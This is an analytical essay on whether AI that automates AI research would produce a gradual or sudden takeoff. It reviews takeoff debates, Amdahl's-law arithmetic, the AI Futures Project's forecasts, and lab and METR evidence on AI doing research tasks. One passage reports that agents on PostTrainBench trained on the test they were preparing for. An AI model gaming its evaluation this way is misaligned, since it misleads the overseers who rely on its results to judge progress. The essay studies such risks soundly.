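The weak point is the assumption that AI perfectly substitutes for human workers. Early AI could instead make those workers more productive, and the economy would then start to speed up sooner. The post's author doubts that this effect is large, but would think a slow takeoff likely if it were.

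### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a project with Kapoor, Narayanan divides technological change into invention, innovation and diffusion. Invention produces new methods, such as language models. Innovation turns them into products, such as an AI code editor. In diffusion, people adopt the products and reorganize their work around them. Factories, for example, gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned the buildings and production lines. A self-improvement loop would speed up invention, but a hospital would still need time to test each new system, train its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes.

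A technology can be "normal" in this sense and still have major, unpredictable effects. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* points out that other powerful technologies, such as cars and social media, had large social effects that nobody could have predicted from the technology alone.

The argument applies to the loop itself only if inventors also depend on what happens when people use their products. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* compares two AI systems to show how much this dependence matters. Waymo's self-driving cars go back about 20 years, but they still couldn't drive on freeways or in snow when the essay appeared, because each stage of development needed careful trials on real roads. The chess program AlphaZero needed only three hours of playing against itself to become better than any human.

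AI research falls between the two. Laboratories can write code and run experiments on their own computers, without customers or roads. But AlphaZero could use the rules of chess to determine who had won and then immediately play another game, whereas a laboratory may wait months to find out whether an idea works in a large model. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore make a strong case that AI will spread slowly through the economy, but a much weaker one that it will improve slowly inside a laboratory.

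Cotra and Narayanan debated this point in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (April 2025). Narayanan argued that AI agents will often have to learn by doing real tasks inside organizations, which takes time, and that people may not want to be experimented on. Mistakes also matter, since a shopping agent that buys the wrong thing does more harm than a research assistant that writes a poor summary.

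Cotra replied that skills might transfer from domains where practice is easy to get. After ten million rounds of practice on video games, an AI system might need only 10,000 real examples to become a lawyer, instead of ten million. Narayanan agreed that strong transfer from games to open-ended tasks would be evidence against the speed limit.

Cotra worried mainly that AI's effects could be "back-loaded". Companies might use AI almost entirely to develop better AI, and neglect products that would be much easier to build later. The outside world would then see little change until very capable systems arrived all at once. Narayanan thought this unlikely, and predicted that the effects on the rest of the world would be gradual whatever happened inside the companies.

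Cotra asked him to imagine AI systems inside the companies rapidly gaining authority over broad areas of work, leading teams and moving large sums of money. He said this would be "really strong evidence" and would substantially change his views. So far this has happened only in part, since people at the companies still set the priorities.

*AI is not normal technology* accepts that the effects of AI may be gradual at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. The objection is fair, because cars, electricity and the internet all spread gradually, yet none of them could take over the work of inventing the next technology.

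### Whether there is a "self" to improve

Eryk Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, doubts that the loop would work and asks what its "self" is. He argues that recent gains in coding and mathematics owe much to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a training method that rewards a model when an automatic check finds its answer correct. He accepts that these gains are real, but getting better at problems with checkable answers doesn't mean getting better at everything else that self-improvement requires.

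Salvaggio argues that each self-improvement loop replaces human judgement with an automatic signal and can only be as good as that signal. Running many copies of the same model doesn't help much, because they tend to converge on the same ideas. He compares a fully closed loop to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker until the sound breaks down into noise.

He supports this with an experiment from summer 2026. Researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and asked the papers' human authors to grade the results. The agents could handle the engineering, but they didn't respond well to feedback and kept pursuing approaches that had plainly failed.

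This is good evidence that those agents lacked research judgement. The microphone comparison is less convincing. Feedback turns to noise when a system's only input is its own output, but an AI laboratory also runs experiments, and a failed training run provides new information that did not come from a model. Salvaggio's argument is much weaker where an experiment can settle the question. The danger he describes is greatest where a model's own assessment determines what counts as good, as it might when choosing a research direction.

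*Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* questions whether a self-running loop in coding and AI research would quickly produce ability in every other field. AI companies once set out to build general intelligence, but they have increasingly concentrated on those two fields.

### Forecasts that ran low

Gradualists rely on trends, so it matters how well people have predicted AI progress from them. The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly.

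Todd forecast faster progress than most. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Most forecasters expected AI to complete three-hour tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026, and it reached that level in April.

Some forecasters did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, almost exactly the actual score. The median was also close on several other benchmarks. The clear miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where AI scored 20 percentage points higher than expected.

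These errors don't show that the trend broke. Todd says he went wrong largely because AI progress had sped up in 2024 and he couldn't tell whether this would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. Progress stayed on the faster trend. He also misread the early scores. When progress is exponential, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%, but it looks much smaller. People who misread a smooth trend this way get little warning from it.

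The results in mathematics are harder for gradualists to explain. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of these problems, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had given this only a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027, because he expected a larger gap between solving difficult problems with known answers and producing new insights. FrontierMath scores had been rising all along, but forecasters couldn't tell from them when AI would start to solve open problems.

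The forecasts for the economy did better. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none. This fits Narayanan's prediction that the outside world would change slowly whatever happened in the laboratories. It fits less well with Christiano's expectation that weaker AI would transform the economy first. If world output doubled during 2031, it would pass his test only if it had already doubled between the start of 2027 and the end of 2030, which would take growth of about 19% a year. If Clark's self-building system arrives by the end of 2028, the economy will probably still look fairly ordinary at that point.

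## The view that closing the loop would break the trend

Yudkowsky thinks progress works differently once an AI can use its own improvements to make further ones, so weaker systems need not transform the world first. If the economy still looks ordinary when AI can build its own successor, that will fit his expectations better than Christiano's. A simpler argument for a sharp speed-up depends on how much the last steps done by humans delay the rest of the work, and it requires no theory of minds.

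### Yudkowsky's argument from reinvestment

Natural selection gave human ancestors better brains, but those brains didn't make natural selection any better at designing the next ones. People later invented farming, science and computers, but couldn't use them to redesign their own brains. An AI could immediately use each gain to find the next. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, therefore treats the debate as a question about "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much ability a mind gains by using the ability it has to improve itself.

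He illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in December 1942. A reaction dies out if k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron gives rise to, is below 1, and grows exponentially if k is above 1. Fermi's pile had a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because a small share of the neutrons come late, from the breakdown of fission products. If the neutrons released immediately by fission had given the same k on their own, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

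Yudkowsky uses the uranium example to show that a small change in the return, or in the delay before reinvestment, can make a slow process explosive, and that someone who doesn't understand the mechanism can't predict this from past readings. He isn't arguing that minds behave like uranium.

For AI, a k below 1 would mean that each improvement took exponentially more effort than the last. Millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would then achieve only a little more than one copy. With k slightly above 1, AI would gradually raise the economy's growth rate. Yudkowsky expects k to be well above 1, because an AI could rewrite its software and rent more computers without waiting for new chip factories. Quick reinvestment makes a large difference because gains compound. An investment that grows by 0.1% an hour multiplies about 6,300-fold in a year, far more than one that returns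 100-fold once a year.

His main evidence comes from evolution. Natural selection didn't take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so brains weren't becoming drastically harder to improve. If constant pressure produced steady gains, pressure that grows with each gain should produce accelerating ones. A participant in *Re: Singularity*, a 1998 mailing-list exchange, wrote the idea as an equation, y′ = P(y), where y is ability and y′ is how fast it grows. If P is constant, because something outside the system does the improving, ability rises in a straight line. If P is proportional to y, ability grows exponentially, and if P rises faster than y, ability grows faster than exponentially.

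Yudkowsky concludes that a self-improving mind without outside help either gets stuck or breaks through into rapid growth, with perhaps only a narrow range in between. Today's AI systems get a lot of help from human researchers, so their steady progress neither contradicts nor confirms his view. The evolutionary record is about brains, and it is weak evidence of how hard it will be for a laboratory to keep improving a language model after making the easy improvements.

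### Hanson's reply

The economist Robin Hanson thinks Yudkowsky is wrong about where improvement comes from. The two argued about this in a series of blog posts in late 2008 and in person in 2011. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson summarized the dispute as being about how "chunky" the undiscovered insights into thinking are. If there are a few very powerful ones, a team that found the first could build an AI that found the next before anyone else, and the team might get far ahead of the rest of the world within weeks.

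Hanson considers such insights rare. According to research on innovation, most of the value comes from many small improvements, and the larger ones usually need many small ones to support them. Farming and industry raised humanity's rate of growth but didn't immediately make it much larger. Hanson attributes the faster growth to better ways of spreading innovations. He also attributes the gap between humans and chimps to culture, which let humans accumulate knowledge but brings only minor benefits until there is enough of it. He expects superintelligent systems to owe most of their ability to vast knowledge and computing power, and comparatively little to clever design.

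Hanson's view of where progress comes from has held up well. Clark bases his forecast on much the same observation, that most AI progress is routine engineering, but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. If progress consists of thousands of small improvements, a laboratory that automates the search for them can speed up without any great insight.

Hanson was also arguing against a particular scenario, which Muehlhauser (2016) quotes in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*. In it, one AI system and a small team, with resources that are tiny on a global scale, find a big innovation and race ahead. The leading AI companies are not tiny. Also, small innovations keep rivals level only if they spread, and the companies keep much of their research to themselves. Yudkowsky listed secrecy and a small number of leading projects among the conditions that would let one project pull away.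 He thought that if returns were high enough, even a seven-day lead could become decisive. In that case, Christiano's slightly worse AI would exist but have no time to change anything.

In *Foom Debate, Again* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argued more generally that people should reason about AI from tested models of economic growth until they see substantial self-growth in AI itself. Yudkowsky objected that everyone who reasons from past cases picks a different set of cases and gets a different answer. Hanson's advice was more persuasive when AI contributed almost nothing to its own development than it is now.

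### The last human steps set the pace

Suppose a research project takes people 100 days. AI takes over a share of the work, f, and does it s times as fast as they did. The remaining human work takes (1 − f) of the original time, and the AI's part takes f/s. Dividing the old time by the new one gives the speed-up:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

This is Amdahl's law, which Anthropic also applies to the future in which people stay in charge. The table shows what happens when AI works 100 times as fast as people.

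| Share automated | Days of human work | Days of AI work | Total days | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1 |
| 50% | 50 | 0.50 | 50.50 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 20 | 0.80 | 20.80 | 4.8 |
| 90% | 10 | 0.90 | 10.90 | 9.2 |
| 95% | 5 | 0.95 | 5.95 | 17 |
| 99% | 1 | 0.99 | 1.99 | 50 |
| 100% | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100 |

Automating the first 80% of the work makes research less than five times as fast, but automating the last 1% doubles its speed, because by then the one remaining day of human work takes as long as everything the AI does.

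Steady automation can therefore produce a late, sharp rise in research speed. If AI took over another ten percentage points of the work each year, research would be 4.8 times as fast after eight years, 9.2 times after nine and 100 times after ten. Faster AI would also have its full effect only once all the work was automated. Making the AI ten times faster would raise the speed-up only from 4.8 to 5.0 if 80% of the work were automated, but from 100 to 1,000 if all of it were.

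The rise is still continuous. Between the ninth year and the tenth, the laboratory passes through 91%, 92% and every other level of automation, and the speed-up passes through every value from 9.2 to 100. One new model might take over the last 1% overnight, but then only the *pace* of research would jump, and capability would rise faster from its existing level. By AI Impacts' definition, closing the loop in this way would not be a discontinuity. However, if capability sped up as much as research did, ten years of progress at the old pace would take about five weeks.

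### Where the arithmetic can fail

The formula assumes that automating some of the work leaves the rest unchanged, but automation also creates new work for people, such as reviewing the code that AI writes. If a laboratory automates 95% of a 100-day project but people must then spend five extra days checking the results, the project takes 10.95 days, and the speed-up is about 9-fold instead of 17-fold. Automation can also reduce the share of the work that needs people. Once experiments take little effort to write, the laboratory can run many rough ones instead of asking an expert to deliberate over a few.

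The automated share must also be measured as a share of time. An AI that could do 95% of the tasks on Epoch AI's list might have automated much less than 95% of the work if the remaining tasks were long.

A more serious problem is that people may not be the only slow part. Suppose 20 of the 100 days are spent waiting for experiments and training runs that faster thinking can't shorten. The project then takes 25.75 days with five days of human work left, a speed-up of 3.9, and 20.8 days with none, a speed-up of 4.8. Closing the loop therefore makes research about a quarter faster, compared with six times as fast if there were no waiting. Much of the disagreement about the last human steps is about this waiting time.

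In a 2023 talk at Anthropic, Davidson described the sceptical end of this debate as the view that even unlimited AI labour could never make AI progress more than two or three times as fast. He himself thought there was a real possibility that software progress, meaning every source of AI progress except extra compute, would become ten times as fast. At that rate, training methods would become about 10,000 times as efficient in one year, an improvement that would otherwise take ten years.

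Davidson considers slow, expensive experiments the strongest objection, but he sees ways to reduce the waiting. AI researchers with plenty of time to think could find bugs before a run starts and stop a run as soon as it has answered the question. They could also focus on improvements that need no large experiments, such as better prompts and tools. A laboratory could also shorten the training of new models. With 10,000-fold better methods, it could train for one month instead of three and still gain more than 3,000-fold.

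These are good reasons to expect less waiting, but they don't show how much less. Davidson himself says nobody has good evidence on this, because there are few examples of a field suddenly receiving a huge amount of extra thinking while everything else stayed the same.

The formula also assumes that AI does the last steps as well as people did. Those steps are likely to include research judgement, since both Anthropic and OpenAI still rely on people for it. A laboratory could drop human review without an equally good replacement, and it would be tempted to, because going from 95% to 100% automation would let it finish about six times as many projects. Its total useful output would still rise slightly even if the average project became only a fifth as useful.

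But an average hides the worst cases, such as a faulty change that gets into the next main model and can then damage every project that model works on. Agents on PostTrainBench have already trained on the test they were preparing for, and a laboratory that let such results through unchecked could record rapid progress while making little. The sharp rise in the table requires both removing the people and having an AI that judges research well.

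### The AI Futures Project's milestones

The best-known forecasts of a sharp speed-up come from the AI Futures Project, which Daniel Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI in 2024 (Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*). Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, though their median dates were somewhat later.

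A reader of the newsletter Interconnects set out the scenario's core argument in a comment. AI first learns to do all of the engineering in AI research. Without its help, people might then need about five more years to build AI that can do the rest of the research. But they would have its help, and if automated engineering made research 4.8 times as fast, as in the 80% row of the table, they would need about one year.

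The group's current forecasts use three milestones:

- **Automated Coder:** an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR):** a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI):** AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

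SAR marks roughly the point at which a company could remove its human researchers and still outdo the best human team of the past. Reaching it doesn't mean that the loop has closed. The test compares AI working alone with people working alone, and the two together might still do better than either, so a company could reach SAR and keep its researchers.

### How the forecasts moved

The group's forecast dates moved earlier during 2026. Kokotajlo's median for Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and to November 2027 by August. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives later medians for his colleagues, with January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Eli Lifland.

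The August update also introduced a simple method for estimating when Automated Coder will arrive, based on researcher uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies a researcher's useful output. The method uses the uplift for coding alone and assumes that the amount above 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the doubling time of the amount above 1 at five months, and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. The amount above 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so the estimated arrival date is May 2028.

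The projected date is sensitive to the doubling time. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested 3.6 months, which would bring the date forward to November 2027. A doubling time of seven months would push it back to early 2029.

Exponential growth in uplift may be a cautious assumption. Under the speed-up formula, with AI 100 times as fast as people, an uplift of 2 means that AI does about 51% of the work, and an uplift of 17 means about 95%. Between those points, uplift's excess over 1 doubles four times, from 1 to 16, and the doublings require about 17, 13, 9 and 5 percentage points of additional automation. Uplift could therefore keep growing exponentially even if automation slowed considerably. Lifland and colleagues also expect uplift to grow somewhat faster than exponentially.

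The largest shift came in November. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect SAR to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately and substantially slows development. They give TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

Their main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic is now making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. From this, they calculate that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was under 4% in the most aggressive version of their model.

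They also calculate that the AI-driven speed-up is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. This is surprising because Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, had found progress on the scenario's numerical predictions running at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Both findings can be true because the earlier grading covered a range of predictions, while the November comparison covers only how much AI speeds up research.

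### What the forecast owes to the loop

Lifland and colleagues dated SAR in six ways, and most of them simply extend a trend.

| Method | Date for SAR | Models AI speeding up research further? |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 | No |
| Extend self-reported researcher uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 | No |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 | No |
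| Extend the growth in uplift per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 | No |
| Davidson's simplified model of a software-driven explosion | Some time in 2027 | Yes |
| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 | Yes |

The forecast for SAR therefore depends surprisingly little on the feedback loop. Extending current trends already gives dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. The full model gives an earlier date, partly because it includes further automation and partly because the runs that match the speed-up tend to start with AI that has better research judgement, about as good as a median researcher's.

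Close agreement between the methods is weaker support than it looks, because several of them rely on evidence from one company, Anthropic. The self-reports may exaggerate how much AI helps, as Lifland and colleagues acknowledge. The February 2027 date deserves particular caution because it comes from the unusual runs of a model in which the current speed-up had been very unlikely. Those runs produce the right speed-up for November 2026, but they may do so for the wrong reasons, in which case their later dates would be unreliable. The group has looked for the source of the error and reached no strong conclusion.

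TED-AI before 2028 depends much more on the loop. If SAR arrived in mid-2027, AI would have about six months to go from replacing the best AI researchers to outperforming top experts in almost everything. The simple trend lines can't support a forecast that far ahead, because they leave out how automated researchers would change the pace of progress. Lifland and colleagues use the full model for this stage. If experiments and training runs became the new bottleneck, SAR could arrive on schedule with TED-AI still years away.

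The same gap affects forecasts of faster progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation could put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, with no clear bottleneck. He accepts that the estimates may be wrong or that a bottleneck may still appear. Amdahl's law is a reason to take a later bottleneck seriously. While people still do much of the work, waiting a few days for an experiment barely affects the total time, so a laboratory might not discover how much its experiments slow it down until AI has taken over almost everything else.

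## What AI can do at each stage of AI research

How sharply research would speed up depends on which steps still need people and how long those steps take. This section follows Epoch AI's six phases of research: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which have a stake in the results, and METR supplies most of the outside checks.

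### Deciding what to work on

OpenAI sorted the output of its researchers' coding agents into Epoch AI's categories and counted the tokens in each. Between January and August 2026, output grew in every category. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January. Technical help and monitoring of training runs then grew notably, while high-level planning remained a minimal share.

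Tokens are a poor measure of planning, though. A program can take thousands of tokens, while a decision to drop a project takes a sentence, so planning might be a small share of the agents' output even if they made every important decision. OpenAI's statement that its staff still set the priorities is better evidence than the token count.

OpenAI also measured how often agents needed help. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded and estimated how long it would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July. People stepped in during over half of the successful tasks estimated at four to eight hours. That figure includes both rescues of failing projects and answers to small questions, so it doesn't show how many of those tasks the agents would have failed alone. It also leaves out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which are probably more common in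 open-ended work.

Anthropic tested judgement more directly. It took sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers had worked with Claude on an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing, and picked 129 moments when the researcher had sent the session off course for a while. Claude models saw only the work up to that moment and suggested a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, chose between the model's suggestion and the researcher's. Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons. Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

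The choice of moments favours the AI, because the researcher had made a poor decision in all of them. Anthropic acknowledges this, and it repeated the test on 127 moments at which the researcher's next move was already strong. The models won only about 20% of those comparisons. Suppose that every decision in a project is either poor or strong in this sense, and that a model wins 64% of comparisons on the poor ones and 20% on the strong ones. About 68% of the researcher's decisions would have to be poor for the model to win half of all comparisons.

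The 20% result also makes it less likely that the judge prefers suggestions from other Claude models. But nobody carried out the suggestions, so the judge had to guess where they would have led. With only 129 moments, chance could move the 64% by about eight percentage points either way. The rise from 51% is fairly good evidence that models are getting better at spotting a researcher's mistakes, but poor evidence that they would do better than the researcher if they were in charge.

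These are also small decisions. Anthropic argues that daily research is largely a chain of such next steps, and much of it is. But every step can be sensible even if the question wasn't worth asking. Choosing how to allocate a year's compute is also a different kind of problem from choosing what to check next in a faulty program.

### Designing experiments

The best demonstration of AI designing experiments dates from April 2026, when Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The test measures how much of the gap a method recovers between the weak supervisor's own score and the strong model's score when it trains on correct answers. If those scores were 60 and 80 points, a method that reached 70 would recover half the gap.

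Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents recovered 97% in a combined 800 hours of work, using roughly $18,000 of compute. They proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings with each other.

The agents designed every experiment themselves, a freedom that most tests of AI research don't allow. The comparison with the two researchers is uneven because the agents worked about ten times as many hours, assuming each researcher worked a 40-hour week. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. The result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells, and that transfer matters most to a laboratory that wants to improve its next main model.

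METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, a task with no ready-made rubric, and its researchers scored the results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, says METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also says METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both can be true if an evaluation can barely meet a minimum standard and still not be worth running.

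This weakness matters more to the loop than most because evaluations determine what counts as an improvement. If a laboratory's AI can't design good evaluations, people have to keep writing them, however well the AI does everything else. The weakness could also disappear within a model generation or two, if the change over the past year is any guide.

### Building

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, up from a low single-digit percentage before the company launched Claude Code in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have publicly given figures of 90% or more, but those figures include scripts and experimental code that never reach the main codebase.

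In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. An engineer who used to merge 100 lines a day would now merge 800, of which Claude would write at least 640. Even if 100 of those replaced the engineer's original lines, at least 540 would be additional code.

Some of that code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer who oversaw the work estimated that it would have taken a person four years. Anthropic accepts that a line count measures only quantity and that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, so it implies a much smaller rise in research speed.

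Quality is harder to measure. Many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, though some disagreed. On the most open-ended coding tasks, where the engineer can't say in advance what the answer should look like, a Claude model judged that Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.

In one of these tasks, a routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little else. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging option responsible, then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, while a person would have needed two to three days. The engineer still had to notice the problem and decide it was worth solving.

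Claude now also reviews every proposed change to Anthropic's code. When Anthropic tested the reviewer on old changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. That is useful because capable engineers had missed all of these bugs.

### Running experiments

Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. The new code must pass the same correctness checks as the old. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up. In April 2026, Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

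If the original code took 100 minutes to run, Opus 4's version would take 33, the researcher's 25, and Mythos Preview's just under two. Claude clearly outperforms people who have a working day for the task, but it is less clear how it compares with a specialist who has a month. The size of the gain also depends on how inefficient the starting code is, and Anthropic warns against treating it as the speed-up to expect in real training.

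Anthropic's automated research test is also small. Prime Intellect, an AI company, points out that it runs on an ordinary processor rather than the specialized chips that laboratories use to train large models. In its own experiment, Prime Intellect had 18 models try to improve the training of a small language model. They worked unattended in 153 runs that lasted up to eight days on eight high-end chips. Even at that scale, the company is not strongly convinced that the methods agents find would carry over to real training.

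METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that tested the same kind of work with people involved. Participants had eight hours to speed up a fine-tuning script, and METR randomly assigned each of them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight. Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than most, because more motivated or skilled people couldn't choose the better model. But the pilot compared the two models with each other, so it doesn't show what either could do without a person.

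By mid-August 2026, OpenAI counted 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour by its researchers. A workday is eight hours, so this is equivalent to about three agents running throughout each researcher's workday. Before June, the agents' total hours had been below the researchers'.

OpenAI measured how long its agents ran, although Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported the figure as more than three days of "research output" per human day. Running time can overstate output, because an agent that spends all night on a dead end adds as much to the total as one that spends the night finding a better training method. It could also understate output, because agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. Use is also very uneven. The median researcher by agent use consumed over $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI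 charges customers, and those at the 90th percentile consumed more than $7,000.

More direct signs suggest that agents have taken over some of the work of keeping experiments running. Several OpenAI teams held office hours to help researchers with experiments that wouldn't run. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also post fewer questions in one of the main internal technical support channels. The number of experiments per active researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI's supply of compute had also grown a great deal, so agents may explain only part of the increase.

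In METR's earlier tests, AI agents often beat people on cheap, simple tasks but fell behind as budgets and difficulty grew. METR later compared agents with people on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder reports that human contestants spent about $2,500 for each 1% cut in training time. The pattern of agents falling behind on larger budgets may already be changing. METR (2026) considered Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, mainly because it did so well on a low-budget version of the speedrun.

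### Analysing results and communicating them

Interpreting an experiment requires judging whether its result supports a claim. This is a different skill from finding a bug when code either works or doesn't, which agents can do. METR (2026) found that Claude Mythos 5, given an open-ended research task in June 2026, made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritize. The agents in the NeurIPS experiment that Salvaggio cites had a related problem, as they kept pursuing approaches that had plainly failed.

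METR also asked models to score philosophical arguments, and the models did worse than people, Newsroom America reports. Like scoring arguments, AI research involves judgments that no program can check, such as whether a surprising result on a small model deserves a large and expensive follow-up.

There is less evidence on communication than on the other stages. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, which researches AI and writes about it. None met Epoch AI's standard for its employees, although two had the highest scores on its own index of AI capability. A loop without people might not need polished reports, so failing at communication is less of an obstacle than failing at analysis. But a system that can't accurately tell another agent what it found would still waste a lot of compute.

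### How long a task AI can finish

Time horizons measure how large a task an AI can complete, whatever the stage of research. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR first pays skilled people to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. It estimates the length of most tasks as the geometric mean of the successful completion times, so a task that three people finish in two, four and eight hours counts as a four-hour task. Each AI model then attempts every task six times, and reviewers check for reward hacking.

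METR next fits a curve that gives the chance of success, p, for a task that takes a person time t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the time horizon, because p is one half when t equals h. The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon would succeed on 80% of four-hour tasks, but it would reach 99% only on tasks of about ten minutes. A model with a long horizon can therefore still fail often on fairly short tasks.

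The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can work by itself. An agent may finish a two-hour task in minutes. Repeated attempts help less than one might hope. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running more copies would do little for the tasks it always fails.

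In May 2026 METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more, the limit of what its tasks could measure. A good estimate requires tasks that the model often fails, and METR was beginning to run out of these for the strongest models. It had expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 in January, but only 31 of those take a person eight hours or longer, and it had measured human times for just five of them and estimated the rest (METR, 2026). Measuring these times is slow and expensive because it requires paying experts to work for days on a task they may never finish.

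Because there are so few hard tasks, the estimated horizons depend heavily on choices in the analysis. In March, METR (2026) reported that fixing a single modelling mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 16 hours could be anywhere from 7 to 37 hours. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

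Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor may not always represent the same amount of progress, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises steadily beyond 30 minutes. Extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours. If anything, this makes the recent part of the trend more impressive than the early part.

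*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Models' ability on tasks with checkable answers was still growing exponentially, but their judgement remained weaker than their coding.

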